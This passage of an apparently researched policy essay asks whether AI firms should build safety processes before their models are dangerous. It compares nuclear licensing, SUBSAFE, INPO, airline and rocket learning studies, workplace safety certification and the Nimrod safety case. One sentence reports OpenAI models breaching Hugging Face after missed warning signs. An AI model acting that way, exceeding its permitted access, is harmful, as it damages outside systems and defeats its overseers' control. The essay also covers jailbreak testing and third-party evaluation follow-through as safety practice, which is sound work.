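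A more informative measure would be how long each company's dangerous models were in public use before their safeguards worked. That was roughly zero for Anthropic's first level 3 model and several weeks for Grok 4. Regulators could ask every developer for each dangerous model's release date and the date its safeguards worked. They would also have to require evaluations, because a firm that never tests its models won't report that one was dangerous.

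## Whether organizations learn safety before accidents happen

The AI companies that prepared early were also richer and more worried about safety, so their records can't show how much the preparation itself helped. Nuclear power, submarines, rockets and airlines have much longer records, which help test whether people can learn to handle a danger while nothing dangerous is happening, as early preparation assumes. If organizations learn mainly from their own disasters, a safety team at a firm with a harmless model will learn very little.

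### Ten years of work before the first reactor

A country building its first nuclear power plant has to create most of its safety system before the reactor holds any fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the world's main nuclear cooperation body, publishes a method for doing this, the *Milestones Approach*. The *Milestones Approach* estimates that a country takes about 10 to 15 years to go from first considering nuclear power to operating its first plant.

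In the first phase, the country studies whether it wants nuclear power. In the second, it prepares to sign contracts and start construction, and in the third it builds the plant and gets ready to run it. At the end of each phase, officials check their progress on 19 issues, including laws, staffing and emergency planning, and decide whether the country is ready to go on. The IAEA says the length of each phase depends on the country's commitment and resources.

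In a recent example, the United Arab Emirates gave its nuclear regulator more than ten years to develop before anyone could load fuel. It set up the regulator in September 2009, according to *FANR, Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant, Unit 1 Operating License*, a factsheet from the state nuclear company, ENEC. ENEC applied for an operating license in March 2015, and the regulator granted one for the first reactor in February 2020, according to Kraev (2020), *Barakah Progress / UAE Regulator Grants Operating Licence For Unit 1*. The UAE government's *Nuclear energy* dates the reactor's commercial operation to April 2021. An Emirati official quoted in *UAE nuclear plant to begin operations soon* (2020) counted 12 years of work up to the license, so the program took about 13 years to reach commercial operation.

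The regulator's staff got plenty of practice in that time. They reviewed a 14,000-page application, carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *FANR issues operating license for Unit 2 of Barakah Nuclear Power Plant* reports that the IAEA also sent 11 major review missions in a decade. If an inspector misread a drawing in 2016, a colleague or a foreign reviewer had years to notice before the mistake could hurt anybody.

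The country's reactor deal also included substantial help with building the necessary infrastructure, according to the American Nuclear Society. Even with that help and plenty of money, the work took over a decade, which supports the view that safety institutions mature slowly.

It is too early to say whether the preparation made the plant safer. By December 2026, the four reactors at Barakah had run for a total of about 16 years. Even if badly regulated reactors had a serious accident once every 500 years of operation, they would have about a 97% chance of running for 16 years without one.

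The UAE also had an advantage over AI firms because it could decide when the danger began. If the inspectors had needed another two years, the regulator could have withheld the license and the reactor would have stayed without fuel. In the timing model, a country can extend its warning time until it has finished preparing. An AI firm may discover that a model is dangerous only after training it.

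### After the Thresher and Three Mile Island

The US Navy built its submarine safety program after a disaster. On April 10, 1963, USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher* (Eccles, 2008) reports that investigators concluded a seawater pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. On December 20, it set up the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE.

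SUBSAFE has a narrow purpose. According to *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013), the program should give "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can control and recover from a flood. The Navy audits the work, and anyone who opens up a certified part of a submarine must document the job and restore the certification afterward.

The Navy lost far fewer submarines after it created SUBSAFE. It lost 16 to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, but most of those losses came before the end of the Second World War, so the years after it make a fairer comparison. In the 18 years after the war, the Navy lost three submarines, including the Thresher in 1963. At that rate it would have lost about eight more in the following 50 years, but it lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification. Orzalli, a retired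 admiral who chaired the program's oversight committee, says the Navy lost no certified submarine in those 50 years. SUBSAFE probably deserves much of the credit, though submarines also improved in other ways and the size of the fleet changed.

The American nuclear industry had a similar experience in March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident raised doubts about how the industry chose, trained and evaluated its reactor operators, according to an account published by the National Academies. Within nine months, the heads of the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and spread good practice.

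INPO's president, Pate (1986), wrote that it evaluated each member company about every 15 months and had completed 231 evaluations by June 1986. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney, who admires INPO and criticizes the government regulator, argues that companies had a strong financial reason to join. Under federal liability law, American nuclear plants effectively insure one another, so an accident at one plant costs all of them money. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

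The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* points to more than 40 years of steady improvement in plant performance. The institute is the industry's trade body, so it has an interest in reporting improvement. It's also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because the government changed its regulation after the accident, operators gained experience, and no comparable group of American plants went without INPO.

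Supporters of waiting could point out that the Navy and the nuclear industry each set up a new institution within nine months of a disaster. A disaster can overcome objections about money and authority that might otherwise delay the work for years. But the Navy had been running submarines for over 60 years and the electricity companies had run reactors for about 20, so both could staff their programs with people who knew the hazard well. A young AI firm would have to find such people first. Founding INPO also took much less time than its first 231 evaluations. And these programs are famous partly because they seem to have worked. People are less likely to remember a disaster after which an organization promised reform and did little.

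A newcomer can sometimes benefit from an institution that others built after a disaster. TerraPower joined INPO before it had a reactor running and was the first advanced-reactor company to join, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. Trailing AI firms could similarly join a comparable body if the leading firms set one up after an accident of their own.

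### Learning from rocket failures

In *Failing to Learn* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested whether organizations generally learn more from failure than from success, a question that histories of single organizations can't answer. They studied orbital launches because a failed launch is hard to hide. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which more than 400 failed.

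The researchers used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes with other factors. The outcome was whether a launch failed, and the main factors were the organization's numbers of past successes and failures. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that organizations with past failures were less likely to have a launch fail than those without any. The researchers found little "significant organizational learning from success", according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

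This is discouraging for anyone who wants to prepare early, because if a firm counts every quarter without a catastrophe as a success, a safety team working on a harmless model will have only successes.

However, part of the result may be a statistical illusion. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a later critique, shows that this kind of regression can find learning where there is none. The researchers generated sets of 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure, so past outcomes had no effect on later ones. When they estimated the chance of failure from the running totals of past successes and failures, the regression usually found a statistically significant effect.

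The problem comes from how the totals grow. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of successes rises. Each stretch ends with a failure, so among outcomes with the same number of past failures, the failure always comes when the number of successes is highest. In the regression, successes therefore appear to make failure more likely, and past failures appear to make it less likely.

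The critique then applies a more reliable method to about 111,600 American liver transplants, looking at each center's most recent operations instead of its whole history. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average of just over 1%. The estimate is imprecise, but it gives no sign that centers learned from the death. This doesn't prove that rocket makers failed to learn, because a lost rocket may prompt a much longer investigation than the death of a surgical patient who was already very ill.

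An industry can also appear to learn because weak firms drop out. The Space Review reports that new companies launching new rockets failed 57% of the time on their second flight but only 33% on their third. It attributes the drop as much to companies closing after two failures as to companies learning. For example, half of all new firms might fail 80% of the time and the other half 20%, with none ever improving. If every firm that failed its first two launches closed, the average failure rate would still drop from 50% on the first launch to 36% on the third.

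### Why varied accidents teach airlines more

The evidence from airlines is somewhat better. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997 to find out whether airlines learned more from errors with many different causes or from errors with similar causes.

They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance, and measured variety with the formula

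variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with one cause scores 0. An accident with four causes, each in a different category, scores 1.39. They then compared each airline's accident rate with the variety of its errors over the previous three years, allowing for its size, age, profits and number of earlier errors.

Airlines whose past errors were more varied later had fewer accidents and incidents. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety was associated with about 1.7 fewer per 100,000 departures, a large difference given the average rate of about four. One additional past error was associated with only about 0.04 fewer.

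An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how this can happen. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. After only one of these accidents, the airline might just have blamed the pilot or the crew. Two such different accidents prompted a deeper investigation, which found that the airline's emphasis on leaving on time had made everyone hurry.

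The critique of failure studies also lists Haunschild and Sullivan's study, but its objections probably matter less here. Haunschild and Sullivan counted past errors over three years instead of an airline's entire history, which is close to the critique's recommended remedy. Their main finding also concerns the variety of errors rather than their number.

A bigger limitation for the question of early preparation is that the researchers couldn't measure variety when an airline had no errors in the previous three years, which was the case for about a third of their data. They corrected for the resulting bias, but the study still can't show how much an airline learns when nothing goes wrong.

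Variety also mainly benefited airlines that flew only a few types of plane. Airlines with mixed fleets learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. A small AI developer with a single family of models is more like an airline with few types of plane. If the result carries over, its team would learn more from five different exercises than from repeating the same exercise five times.

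Organizations don't reliably learn from each other's safety problems. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France hadn't made them. Haunschild and Sullivan use the case to show that airlines under similar rules can learn at different rates. An AI firm that plans to copy the leaders' safeguards could also fail to adopt them, especially if nobody there is responsible for reading about other firms' problems and acting on them.

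### Near misses and rehearsals

An organization that has had no disasters can still study the ones that nearly happened. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, asked how organizations learn when they have few events to learn from. One way is to examine each event in greater detail and from several points of view. Another is to treat near misses and imagined events as experience. A near collision between two planes, for example, can reveal the same faults in procedure as an actual collision.

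A near miss is hard to interpret because it supports opposite conclusions. When pilots narrowly avoid a collision, managers can conclude that the system is dangerous because passengers almost died, or that it works because the pilots avoided the collision. Managers who want to keep to a schedule will usually prefer the second conclusion.

NASA had a near miss of this kind in 2002. Insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission went well, and NASA did little to investigate. A few months later, foam came off during the launch of Columbia, and this time the shuttle was destroyed and its seven crew members died. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have started asking the same questions after Atlantis. Similarly, OpenAI missed or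 failed to act on warning signs in the weeks before its models breached Hugging Face.

Fear of blame makes near misses harder to learn from. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher quoted in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, asked executives what share of their organizations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but they said 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. As a result, many failures went unreported. An AI firm can teach its staff to report mistakes while those mistakes are still minor. This is easier than asking an engineer to admit an error that may already have let somebody steal a dangerous model.

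Commercial aviation has become so safe that accidents and serious incidents no longer provide enough to learn from. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) therefore urges airlines to study ordinary flights as well, including what crews do to keep them safe. A safety team at an AI firm could likewise review a routine release. It might find that the release went smoothly only because one employee happened to remember a missing test.

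Rehearsals can cover events that haven't come close to happening. Airlines put pilots through simulated emergencies for this reason, though Haunschild and Sullivan note that problems can combine in far too many ways to simulate them all. An AI firm could tell its staff on a Friday evening that a model due for release on Monday has failed a weapons test. The drill would show whether anyone can reach the person with the power to stop the release, and whether the sales team has already promised the model to customers. It wouldn't prepare the staff for a danger that nobody thought to include. March and colleagues caution that none of these methods is sure to produce valid knowledge or better performance.

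Some researchers doubt that learning can prevent every accident. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) contrasts normal accident theory with high reliability theory. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed normal accident theory after Three Mile Island, argued that accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies because small faults combine in unexpected ways and spread too quickly for anyone to stop them. Proponents of high reliability theory argue that a well-run organization can prevent them. If Perrow's view applies to AI, a firm's early practice should include recovery, such as cutting off a misbehaving model or withdrawing a release. SUBSAFE, for example, includes preparing submarines for a flood as well as trying to prevent one.

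### How unused knowledge fades

Even useful practice loses its value if an organization forgets it. Linda Argote, who studies how organizations learn, and colleagues described this with a simple model:

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + new experience

K(t) is the organization's stock of useful knowledge in month t, and λ is the share that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 0.9 and nobody practices, 28% of the knowledge remains after a year (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28) and 8% after two.

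The early firm in the worked example finished its safety process in month 18 and needed it in month 30. With a λ of 0.9 and no practice in between, it would have reached the threshold with just over a quarter of its original skill. It would still have had its documents and software, but the staff might no longer have known how to use them.

The 0.9 is only an illustration, but it is close to one of Madsen and Desai's estimates. They found that after a year, launch organizations retained 34% of what they had learned from successes (a monthly λ of about 0.91) and 89% of what they had learned from failures (about 0.99). The critique of their method is a reason to treat both numbers with caution. If they are roughly right, a firm that has had only successes will forget most of what it learned within a year, while lessons from a failure will last much longer.

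Regular practice makes up for much of the loss. The table assumes that λ is 0.9 and that each drill restores the team to full skill.

| Practice | Skill just before the next drill | Average skill over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 73% | 86% |
| Once a year | 28% | 57% |

A firm could develop a dangerous model at any point between drills, so practicing only once a year is a considerable risk. Short quarterly drills needn't be expensive. A firm that can't afford to keep practicing should probably build less of the process at first, or build it later.

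The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) lists several reasons organizations forget: staff turnover, reorganization, new leadership, pressure from investors and the complacency that follows a long period without serious errors. Trailing AI firms may face all of these before their models become dangerous. Turnover is a particular problem for small teams. If one of a firm's two evaluators leaves, the firm could lose half its evaluation experience unless the other has learned the same skills.

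The Navy has tried to keep the memory of the Thresher alive. Eccles marked the 45th and 50th anniversaries of the sinking by explaining why SUBSAFE exists, and many in his audience were too young to remember the accident. An AI firm that has never had an accident can't draw on its own history this way. It can retell other firms' accidents, but the Concorde case suggests that people don't always act on warnings from elsewhere.

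Methods for testing AI go out of date, so an evaluator who forgets how to use a test from two years ago may have lost nothing of value. Skills such as spotting a faulty result or telling a chief executive that a release has to wait are likely to stay useful longer, so a firm should practice them most often.

### Where AI differs from reactors and airlines

The Navy knew what would happen if seawater got into a submarine, and its engineers could test a pipe before sending it to sea. AI evaluators often don't know what a dangerous ability will look like or how an attacker might use it, so they may practice diligently for the wrong danger. This was less of a risk for the Navy and the UAE's regulator.

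Nuclear technology also changes slowly. The license for the first Emirati reactor is expected to last 60 years, and INPO's inspectors could return to the same plant after 15 months. An AI firm may have replaced its best model more than once in those 15 months. Its knowledge would lose value faster than a plant operator's even if nobody left or forgot anything, so the decay estimates from rocket launches may be too optimistic for AI.

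Regulators made much of the learning in these industries possible. The UAE's regulator could keep a reactor unfueled until its questions were answered. American airlines are heavily regulated, and information about accidents spreads efficiently through the industry. Most trailing AI firms have no regulator with comparable powers, and they aren't liable for one another's accidents as American nuclear plants are. An AI firm that finds a dangerous flaw in its safeguards may tell nobody, leaving its competitors to discover the problem themselves.

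In one respect, AI firms are in a better position to learn, because they can produce real failures without hurting anyone. A nuclear regulator can't cause a meltdown to train its inspectors, and even the nine largest American airlines averaged only about three accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996. An AI developer can attack its own filters thousands of times in an afternoon and study every attack that gets through. If its own model is too weak to be a challenge, it can practice on a stronger one that anyone can download. A firm that prepares early can therefore have the kind of failures from which organizations seem to learn most. This works best for jailbreaks, because the team can see whether the model answered. It works less well for weapons tests, because nobody can safely try the model's instructions.

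## Whether formal safety systems reduce harm or produce paperwork

Practicing safety processes on a harmless model is worthwhile only if it changes how people work. Those who favor waiting expect much of it to become paperwork that doesn't improve safety. Workplace safety is a good test of that expectation because thousands of employers have adopted formal safety systems and governments count the injuries.

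### Injuries before and after certification

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace safety, and the basis for today's ISO 45001. Employers had to assess risks, involve workers and have senior managers review the results, and outside auditors checked that they did. The standard set no maximum injury rate, so an employer could earn a certificate without reducing injuries. If formal safety systems mostly produced paperwork, most certified employers would see no drop in injuries.

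Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied the United States by combining records from some of the largest certification bodies with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for 1995 to 2016. The certification bodies supplied just over 1,300 certifications, according to LRQA's podcast episode *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*. The analysis included roughly 300 certified establishments, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. The bureau surveys only a sample of workplaces each year, which probably explains the difference.

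The researchers first found that workplaces that sought certification were already safer. In an early version of the study, each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds that a workplace would adopt the standard in the next two years. For cases serious enough to keep someone off work, the figure was 36%. A simple comparison of workplaces with and without certificates would therefore overstate how much the standard improved safety.

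To avoid this, the researchers matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how their injuries changed. Suppose both start with ten injuries a year. The uncertified one falls to 7.5 because workplaces in general are getting safer, and the certified one falls to six. The certified workplace then has 20% fewer injuries than its match, which is the effect the researchers estimated. Cases in which an injured worker had to change jobs or do restricted work fell by 24%.

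Matching can't remove every difference between the two groups. A new plant manager who worries about safety might apply for a certificate and replace the oldest machines in the same year, and the study's estimate of the certificate's effect would then include the effect of replacing the machines. The study also doesn't show what changed inside the workplaces.

A Danish study of the same standard had a less encouraging result. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified systems with 12,297 that didn't, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification and was 15% lower three years after it, so certification seems to have added almost nothing. The adopters may have made their improvements while preparing for the audit,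 in which case the comparison would not capture them.

Earlier research doesn't settle the disagreement. *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the studies available up to 2004 and found 13 of acceptable quality. Their results were generally positive and none showed harm, but the review concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend for or against these systems. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British research center that appraised the review, reports that the studies each covered between one and 2,029 workplaces. The only high-quality study, a randomized trial, measured whether employers put a system in place and did not report on injuries.

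The voluntary programs in the review were mainly at large companies, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007). The reviewers excluded research that wasn't peer-reviewed. A company that sets up a safety system and sees no improvement has little reason to publish that result, so the lack of bad results is less reassuring than it seems.

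Formal safety systems probably reduce injuries meaningfully in some places. But employers that are already safer also tend to be the ones that adopt them, and AI firms that publish good safety frameworks were likely safer to begin with too.

### Certificates without prevention

In *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022) looked directly at whether an employer's procedures lead to practical precautions, which injury counts don't show. They surveyed Danish workplaces about their procedures, such as risk assessments and management reviews, and separately about prevention, such as safety instructions and measures against accidents.

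Denmark gave employers a good reason to seek a certificate for show, because a certified workplace was exempt from a visit by the labor inspectorate and got a smiley face on the regulator's website. In the study, a workplace counted as weak on procedures or prevention if its score fell in the range of the bottom 40% of uncertified workplaces.

| | 630 certified workplaces | 1,917 uncertified workplaces |
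|---|---|---|
| Strong on both | 69% | 45% |
| Strong procedures, weak prevention | 15% | 15% |
| Weak procedures, strong prevention | 10% | 15% |
| Weak on both | 7% | 25% |

The second row shows the pattern expected from decoupling, which is no more common among certified workplaces than among the others. Workplaces with stronger procedures also tended to have stronger prevention. Among uncertified workplaces, 62% of those with weak procedures were also weak on prevention, compared with 25% of those with strong procedures. Among certified workplaces with strong procedures, 18% were weak on prevention.

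The survey is fairly good evidence against the view that formal process usually replaces real precautions. But its answers are self-reported, and a manager who keeps up appearances for an auditor may do the same in a questionnaire. It also covers a single period, so it can't show whether procedures led to prevention or careful managers simply did both.

The 7% in the last row are a problem for anyone who relies on certificates, because these workplaces had passed an outside audit but were weak even on procedures, the main thing an auditor examines.

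Certified and uncertified workplaces hardly differed on risk assessment, which Danish law requires of all employers. That may help explain why certification did so little to reduce accident rates, because employers had to do part of the work anyway. Most trailing AI firms have fewer legal duties, so a voluntary process could make more of a difference.

### Results for small firms

Canada's Certificate of Recognition is a voluntary safety audit that earns employers lower insurance premiums and sometimes an advantage in bidding for contracts. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified firms. Injuries that kept people off work fell 14% more at the certified firms. *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system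 lead to...* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 others and found a difference of 28%.

Some of the improvement at certified firms may exist only in the records. In Ontario, certification made no difference to injuries that didn't keep anyone off work. In Alberta, disabling injuries, a broader category that includes cases where the worker stays on lighter duties, fell only 3% more at certified firms. The systems may mainly prevent the worse accidents, but an employer can also reduce its lost-time figures by bringing a worker with a broken wrist back the next day to answer phones. Reassigning workers can't explain all of the improvement, because Ontario's "high-impact" injuries fell 20% more at certified firms, and the American study also found a drop in restricted-work cases.

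Small firms benefited least. In Ontario, Macpherson and McLeod found no effect at small firms or at firms outside construction. In Alberta, employers with ten or fewer staff can use a simpler version of the program, and the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports no effect among these employers. The simpler audit may be too easy, or a builder with eight employees may already know about the loose scaffolding and gain nothing from writing it down.

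A trailing AI firm may have several hundred employees but only a handful working on safety. If its four evaluators already tell each other about every failed test over lunch, a reporting committee won't help them much. It may still help engineers in other departments, who aren't part of those conversations.

Small firms can also adopt formal systems for show without outside pressure. *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises*, a study of a quality-management standard, drew on 65 interviews at eight Spanish firms. It traced symbolic adoption mainly to circumstances inside the firms, whereas most earlier researchers had blamed outside pressure. Eight firms are too few to establish a general rule, but the result gives reason to doubt that a firm could avoid adopting a safety process for show just by waiting until a regulator requires one.

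The Canadian audits also give some idea of which parts of a safety system matter. Among certified construction firms in British Columbia, those that scored 96% or more had fewer injuries than those that barely reached the required 80%. Link2Build's *Measuring the ‘COR effect’* lists the six of the audit's 14 elements that accounted for most of the difference: hazard assessment and control, training and communication, inspections, investigations and reporting, emergency preparedness, and records and statistics. Most of these involve finding problems or preparing to deal with them, but the list also includes record-keeping, so some paperwork is useful.

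### The Nimrod safety case

A formal process can also fail completely. The British military uses safety cases for its aircraft, much as Google plans to for its most dangerous models. One of those military safety cases is now a standard example of how the process can go wrong.

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

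The aircraft had pipes as hot as 400 degrees in a fuselage compartment that fuel could reach. Manufacturers had created this danger through changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. On the day of the fire, the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refueling. The crew couldn't get to the compartment, and it had no automatic system for putting out fires.

Military rules introduced in 2002 required a safety case for each type of aircraft, to find this kind of hazard. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A Ministry of Defence team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser. The executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how all three organizations failed.

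BAE listed the fire risk from the hot pipes as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.

The ministry's team put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and approved BAE's work without reading its reports carefully. When the team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself, it rated one of them, H73, "Tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off, without having read any of the reports.

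Staff at the Nimrod's home base might have objected to the safety case, but Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that they had no part in writing it and very few knew it existed. The team also gave too little weight to a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

Haddon-Cave blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Finding hazards looks like a formality to people who already believe an aircraft is safe. Financial pressure made this worse. According to *The Nimrod Review*, a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years, along with constant reorganization, distracted the ministry's support organization from keeping aircraft safe to fly.

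A safety team at a trailing AI firm also starts by believing that its model is safe anyway. This is true at first, so the team can approve eight releases without reading the reports closely and be right each time. Being right makes the habit more dangerous, because the team may then approve the ninth release the same way even if that model is unsafe.

The review is strong evidence that a bad safety process can be worse than none. Haddon-Cave says safety cases had "lulled people into a sense of false security". Without a safety case, the ministry would at least have known that nobody had checked. One accident can't show how often this happens, but Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. At an earlier inquiry into a British rail crash, one witness similarly complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good.

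Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and concluded that a careful one would have found the fire risk and prevented the deaths. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" because the name "safety case" encourages writers to prove that something is safe. He recommended that each type of aircraft have a single short case for its whole life, backed by one register of risks. The military would write it in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft.

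He also wanted an independent body to oversee military aircraft safety. He told the Piper 25 oil and gas conference that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations and that the Military Aviation Authority had begun carrying them out. The authority's guidance, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "safety case" but has a chapter on the pitfalls, with the Nimrod as an example.

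### What happens to findings about AI models

Somebody had recorded Hazard H73, but it stayed open. Many findings about AI models may also have been recorded and left unresolved. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines what AI companies did when outsiders found problems. It covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 179 met the paper's criteria for a significant risk.

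Of the 179, 154 (86%) had no identifiable public response from the company that was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. Governments and other policymakers took up only 40 of the 211 traceable adverse findings, and just one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% almost certainly overstates how often companies do nothing, because a response counted only if the company announced it and credited the finding. If a company blocked a reported jailbreak without announcing it, the finding counted as having no response. But even if companies quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have left 77 significant risks unaddressed. Outsiders can't tell which ones, so they can't distinguish companies that act on findings from those that only record them.

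The study measures what companies do with outside evidence, but most testing happens inside the companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, and found that 68% were internal. Some outside evaluators also received money from the developers they helped evaluate.

Outside evaluators often can't look closely either. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Readers then learn little about the results. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. An evaluation reported this way can reassure people much as QinetiQ's signature did.

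A developer can also suppress a bad result by contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns about exit clauses, which let a company stop an evaluator from publishing its findings, so that the public learns only that a review took place. METR had a better arrangement for its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it confidential information and let it publish without their approval, although METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

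### Conditions a trailing firm can meet now

*Making occupational health and safety management systems 'work'* (Madsen, Kirkegaard and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 studies of OHSAS 18001 and concluded that it succeeds only when employers make safety part of ordinary business, learn from experience, care about the result, adapt the system to their own needs, and follow through on practical prevention.

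Certified Danish workplaces differed most from uncertified ones in how well they integrated safety with management and operations, scoring 87 out of 100 compared with 60. An AI firm can integrate safety in this way while its models are weak. It can put its dangerous-capability tests on the same release checklist as its tests for crashes and slow responses, so that the engineer who ships the model sees all the results together.

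The firm also needs real problems to solve, and it will have some even while its model is harmless. If an outside specialist discovers that two former contractors can still copy the model weights, the firm should record the problem with a named owner and a deadline, and close it only after someone other than the owner has tried the old accounts and failed to get in. The firm can then calculate what share of its serious findings it has fixed, a figure that Casper and his co-authors couldn't establish from public records. If that share is low while the model is harmless, it is unlikely to rise when fixes become more expensive.

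Some safeguards work even if staff stop paying attention. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of 100 studies, found that engineering controls, such as guards on machines, reduce injuries more than other approaches. The equivalent at an AI firm might be a server that requires two people's approval to release model weights, or a test environment with no internet connection. Such controls are less likely to be just for show, because anyone can test them by trying to get past them. A firm can build both of these controls before its models are dangerous.

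Authority is harder to establish early. The Nimrod team should not have been able to give its approval while 40% of the hazards were open. A trailing firm can already forbid anyone to approve a release while a potentially catastrophic hazard has no rating, and require that the approver be senior enough to refuse. But a weak model will rarely test these rules. The firm will find out whether its chief executive respects them only when an unrated hazard blocks a valuable release.

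Outside checking may be easier to arrange early than late. A firm with a harmless model has little to fear from publication, so it can sign a multi-year contract that has no exit clause and lets an evaluator publish without the firm's approval. Once a model might produce an alarming result, the firm's lawyers will probably resist such terms, but getting out of a contract already signed would attract attention. However, it is difficult to find an evaluator with time for a weak model.

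The evaluator also has to check the firm's assessment, not just sign it. The firm could ask it to rate ten of the firm's 50 listed hazards without seeing the firm's own ratings. If the two disagree about four of them, the firm should look again at all 50. One objection to Haddon-Cave's advice to write safety cases in-house is that companies are poor at checking their own work. This arrangement answers it, because the people who know the system write the assessment and someone who doesn't work for them looks for mistakes.

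Finally, somebody has to remove useless steps. Haddon-Cave noticed that consultants made safety cases long partly to justify their invoices, and an AI firm's safety staff may feel a similar need to justify their salaries when nothing is going wrong. Once a year, the firm could ask which result of each test or form would change a decision, and whose. If nobody can answer, the firm should drop that step. It shouldn't drop a test merely because the test has never raised an alarm, provided the team has tried it on a model that should trigger it.
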